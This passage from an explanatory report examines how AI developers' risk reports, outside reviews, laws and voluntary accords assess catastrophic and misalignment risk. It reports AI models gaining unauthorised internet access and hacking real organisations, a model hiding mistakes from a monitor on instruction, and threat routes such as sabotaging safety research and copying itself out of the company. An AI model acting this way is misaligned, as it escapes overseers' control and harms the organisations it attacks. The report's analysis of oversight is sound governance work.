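
Mowshowitz accepts the first claim for now but rejects the sixth, because a company that has failed to notice a severe problem is unlikely to have prevented its effects. He also doubts the seventh. Anthropic lists eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic designed its safeguards with these routes in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about a route it didn't foresee.

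His most concrete objection is to Anthropic's argument that it would notice seriously misaligned behaviour. Its models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs and hacked real organisations in three incidents, and the company found out only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to review its records.

The August report also includes a review of the misalignment argument, written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The review raises at least one sensible concern, that Anthropic's training may have affected the tests the company uses to measure alignment. A model can be a useful critic, but its approval of an argument about misalignment is weak evidence, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

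### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In October METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and methodology in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change its conclusions.

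Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

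A smoke alarm with a dead battery is silent whether or not the house is on fire, so the owner learns nothing from its silence.

A Risk Report can have the same problem. Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. The company's method gives a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk really is low, but also 80% of the time when it is high. After reading "low", the director should still put the chance of high risk at:

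(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 17%

The report has barely changed the estimated chance of a serious problem. If the method gave a false "low" only 10% of the time, that chance would fall to under 3%. A board therefore needs to know how often the method would miss a serious problem. Staff could estimate this by training some models to be misaligned and testing whether assessors can identify them without being told which they are.

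METR had already found a similar weakness in the February report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

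In both cases the verdict was probably right, and it would be unfair to treat METR's criticism as evidence that Anthropic's models were dangerous. But a board told only that the outside reviewers agreed would miss the more important finding that it couldn't rely on the same method next time.

### When the verdict should expire

If risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the verdict becomes less reliable with each more capable model. The August report describes an internal Anthropic model, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff were already using it to write software and generate training data. The report's assessment covers Model 2, but its successors will need a new one.

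Limits on a model's ability are also becoming harder to demonstrate. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's visible mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a test the model fails.

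Developers sometimes base one model's risk rating on another's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, compared the model with Fable 5, which Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new signs of misalignment. Such comparisons save work and are often sound, but the second rating depends on the first. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low", which gives readers a reason to reconsider the rating of Opus 5 as well.

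A better precedent is Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which stated the conditions under which its analysis would also apply to a later model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 met these conditions but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the original verdict didn't automatically extend to those two.

A report to the board could go further and name the evidence that would overturn each main claim. The thresholds below are invented.

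| Claim | Evidence that would overturn it |
|---|---|
| The model can't hide what it is doing | When testers tell it to hide its reasoning, monitors miss more than 1 case in 10 |
| Staff would notice serious misbehaviour | Someone outside the monitoring team finds a serious incident first |
| The model is too limited to cause a catastrophe | It passes the hardest available tests, or staff start using a more capable model |

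The first condition could realistically be met, since OpenAI's monitor missed most of the mistakes that Astra hid on instruction. A similar result for one of Anthropic's models would seriously weaken its first claim. Once a condition is met, staff should treat the verdict as expired and tell the board, rather than wait up to six months for the next report. The company could restrict the model's access until someone has made a new argument.

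### What outside reviewers can check

Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems. In August, while gathering records of test runs to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these records contained a fourth incident in which one of the company's models had gained unauthorised access to a real system. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

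Giving an outside reviewer more access doesn't by itself let the public check the reviewer's verdict. In the October review, METR gave an uncensored opinion based on limited access. For its November work on automated research, METR saw far more, including extensive private data. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers had to take much of this better-informed opinion on trust.

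Anthropic's policy sets a higher standard for a full external review. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see the report with almost no redactions, and be free to publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The October review did not meet this standard because Anthropic could have vetoed it. The policy requires a full review only if a significantly redacted report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust had not asked for one when the August report came out, but the first condition may soon apply because Anthropic now says it has met that threshold.

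In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to what employees have, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has about 35 employees, some with close social ties to people at AI companies. It accepts no payment from developers but uses their models for free. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

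METR's published criticism of Anthropic is good evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The objections about staff and authority are harder to answer. METR can't examine most of what happens at a company with thousands of employees, and it can't order Anthropic to change anything. Legal authority isn't enough by itself, though. JPMorgan's supervisor had it, but didn't ask about the bank's breaches when it received reports of them.

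Reviews also need to arrive in time for the directors to use them. Under Anthropic's policy, a full external reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, so the executives may have acted on the report before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have these reviews finished before the board considers the report. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after the report was published. The first came out more than three months after the date on which Anthropic had assessed its models.

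## What laws and codes require developers to spell out

Anthropic voluntarily lets METR review its reports, but lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York now require the largest AI developers to put their approach to catastrophic risk in writing. These lawmakers leave each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to meet those duties, and companies that don't sign must comply by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

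The chapter touches every link between a board's statement and the report it gets back, though some only lightly.

| Link | What the Code requires |
|---|---|
| Statement | Criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons, but no particular level |
| Measurable level of risk | Measurable tiers based on what a model can do, though estimates of the risk itself may be in words |
| Share for each threat | A verdict on each risk and on the overall risk, but no division of a total |
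| Capability threshold | At least one tier that the model has not reached |
| Required safeguard | An outline of the protection needed at each tier |
| Release criterion | No further development, release or use unless the risk is acceptable |
| Stop condition | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model if necessary |
| Report back to the board | Assurance to the board, or another independent body, that risk management is adequate |

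The most demanding rule requires a company to justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This is close to the test of a genuine cascade. However, the company also decides what "acceptable" means, and the Code lets it describe a risk as "moderate", or as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. It could rate its cyber risk moderate, declare moderate risks acceptable and argue that its tiers keep the risk at that level.

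CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making companies define their criteria in advance, because they can't then adjust their tolerance to suit a release. This protection is limited, because a company may update its framework at any time if it records how and why. Within five business days, it must give the unredacted text to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission. The office could object that the new version no longer met the Code's requirement to be state of the art, but the company might already have released the model.

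The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. Suppose the invented developer's next tier begins at 60% on a hacking test, and a new model scores 50%. If better prompting might have added 5 points and new tools might add another 6 after release, the score could reach 61%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. The developer also needs a margin in case attackers bypass the safeguards or somebody switches them off, as happened with Anthropic's filters for contractors.

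METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches the tier for cyberattacks if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer would then need to check the identity of users of the most dangerous abilities and meet a set level of security against theft of the weights. METR wrote the document as a template and says it does not believe that the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a framework can have measurable tiers and matching safeguards and still permit too much risk.

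The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on these companies since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company must explain in detail in its Model Report to the AI Office why it accepts the remaining risk, so officials can challenge a weak argument even without setting a maximum level of risk themselves. Judging these arguments takes expertise, and in 2025 the Code's lead drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

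### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve at least one of these:

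- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how it sets and assesses capability thresholds and applies mitigations based on the results. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews those assessments and mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company. One clause, which METR quotes, covers how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

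If a company doesn't follow its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The maximum is a thousandth of the damage that counts as a catastrophe, so the publicity may worry a large company more than the fine.

The penalty also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises that its safeguards will fail in at most 0.4% of attempts, and another promises "appropriate" safeguards. If both developers' safeguards fail 2% of the time, the first has clearly broken its promise, while the second can argue that 2% was appropriate. The EU partly corrects this by requiring measurable tiers, but only for capabilities.

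New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the duty to publish and follow a framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which would have given courts a standard for the risk itself, though one expressed in words rather than numbers.

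Neither state sets a level of acceptable risk. The word "material" helps determine which risks a company has to address, but neither law attaches a probability to it.

### How OpenAI answers these demands

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives three tiers for each of three risks.

| Tier | Cyberattack | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Loss of control |
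|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps with known methods | Adds little to a search engine, or gives experts minor help | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Lets small groups attack on a larger scale | Helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Works about as well as an expert, and can reliably evade detection |
| 3 | Breaks into well-defended systems without human help | Helps experts create a dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one by itself | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitors can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

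The third column is the newest part, and OpenAI calls most of it exploratory. It will also be the hardest to apply, because a model at the top tier could hide the abilities that put it there. Testers would have to act when they can't rule those abilities out.

OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk in four steps.

1. Before release, staff run tests with scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new tier.
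2. They check those results against other evidence, such as expert testing, and make a "holistic judgment" about the tier.
3. They consider the scale and probability of the harm that could remain after safeguards, add a safety margin, and decide whether the residual risk is within "acceptable levels".
4. If it isn't, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If it is, staff record why, and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons would no longer hold.

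The fourth step gives OpenAI a clear rule against releasing a model that fails, and a reason to reopen a decision when circumstances change. The safety margin is less complete. To allow for underestimating a model, OpenAI treats the model's best test result as the least it can do, and has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The EU Code also requires a margin for overestimating the safeguards, but the framework gives no example of one.

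A probability is missing at each point where one would help outsiders judge the decision:

- The definition of systemic risk covers "foreseeable and material" risks without a minimum likelihood.
- The tiers refer to "substantial" or "meaningful" help, but not to how much that help raises the chance of a catastrophe.
- OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but publishes no estimate.
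- It compares the remaining risk with "acceptable levels" that it doesn't state.
- It calls its safety margins "appropriate" without giving their size.

The figures in OpenAI's definition of harm differ slightly from California's. OpenAI refers to more than 50 deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the state's definition but not OpenAI's figure, although OpenAI's broader phrase "severe harm" might still cover it.

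The May framework also seems to fall short of the EU Code on harmful manipulation, such as using AI to interfere in an election. The Code requires tiers for this risk, and OpenAI sets out none. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses such risks better than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, because the danger comes from thousands of coordinated accounts rather than one persuasive post. But it leaves the company without a tier that would trigger stronger protection.

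The other problem arose in September. The top cyber tier has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*, and OpenAI concluded that Astra had met that threshold. Astra has therefore probably reached the top tier, but the Code requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. To comply, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier for cyberattacks.

The published framework is only a summary of the document that OpenAI prepares for the EU. The AI Office is entitled to the full version, which may contain the missing tiers and estimates.

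### The White House Accord

The US government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers.

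1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

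The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Date | What each company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a plan and timetable for technical controls |
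| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, convened an independent committee of its board |

The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. They may also start before the minimum standards exist, which could be useful if the companies let them criticise a draft. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the board committee will review compliance with the Accord at its first meeting. The directors could find full compliance without discussing how much catastrophic risk their company was running.

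Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. A company could make some of them enforceable sooner by writing them into its California framework, because the state can penalise a developer for not following its framework.

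### What an auditor could test

The Accord, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls for auditors to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An auditor can do much of this even if the board has only said that risk must be low. Similarly, an inspector at the swimming pool could check the rota for one lifeguard per 25 swimmers, and check whether everyone got out when the water was cloudy.

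At an AI developer, the auditor could look for periods when a filter was off, trigger a false alarm to time the response, and check that every breach reached the board. It could also follow up on warnings from staff. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor with access to the company's emails might have found those concerns in time.

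An auditor needs a pass mark from the company to judge whether a working control is good enough. Suppose the auditor plants 300 examples of misbehaviour in the company's records and the company's monitor catches 291, or 97%. The monitor would fail if the company had required 99%, but if the company had required only "robust" monitoring, the auditor could report the 97% without being able to say whether it passed. The auditor could choose its own pass mark, but it would then be deciding how much risk the company may take, which is the board's job.

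Meeting even a 99% requirement would show only that the monitor hit its target. To judge whether the target was strict enough, the auditor would need the argument that connects it to the board's accepted risk. The auditor could check that the argument covers every known threat, that the safeguards don't all depend on the same assumption, and that the company's method can produce a rating other than "low". Each check could expose a bad argument, but a company could pass them all and still run more risk than its directors meant to accept.

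The auditor could also test the directors' statement by asking each director separately, as Sherman Kent asked his colleagues, what probability they meant by "low" when they approved it. If their answers ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the auditor should report that the board has not yet agreed on a risk appetite, and that nobody can audit the company against one until the board does.
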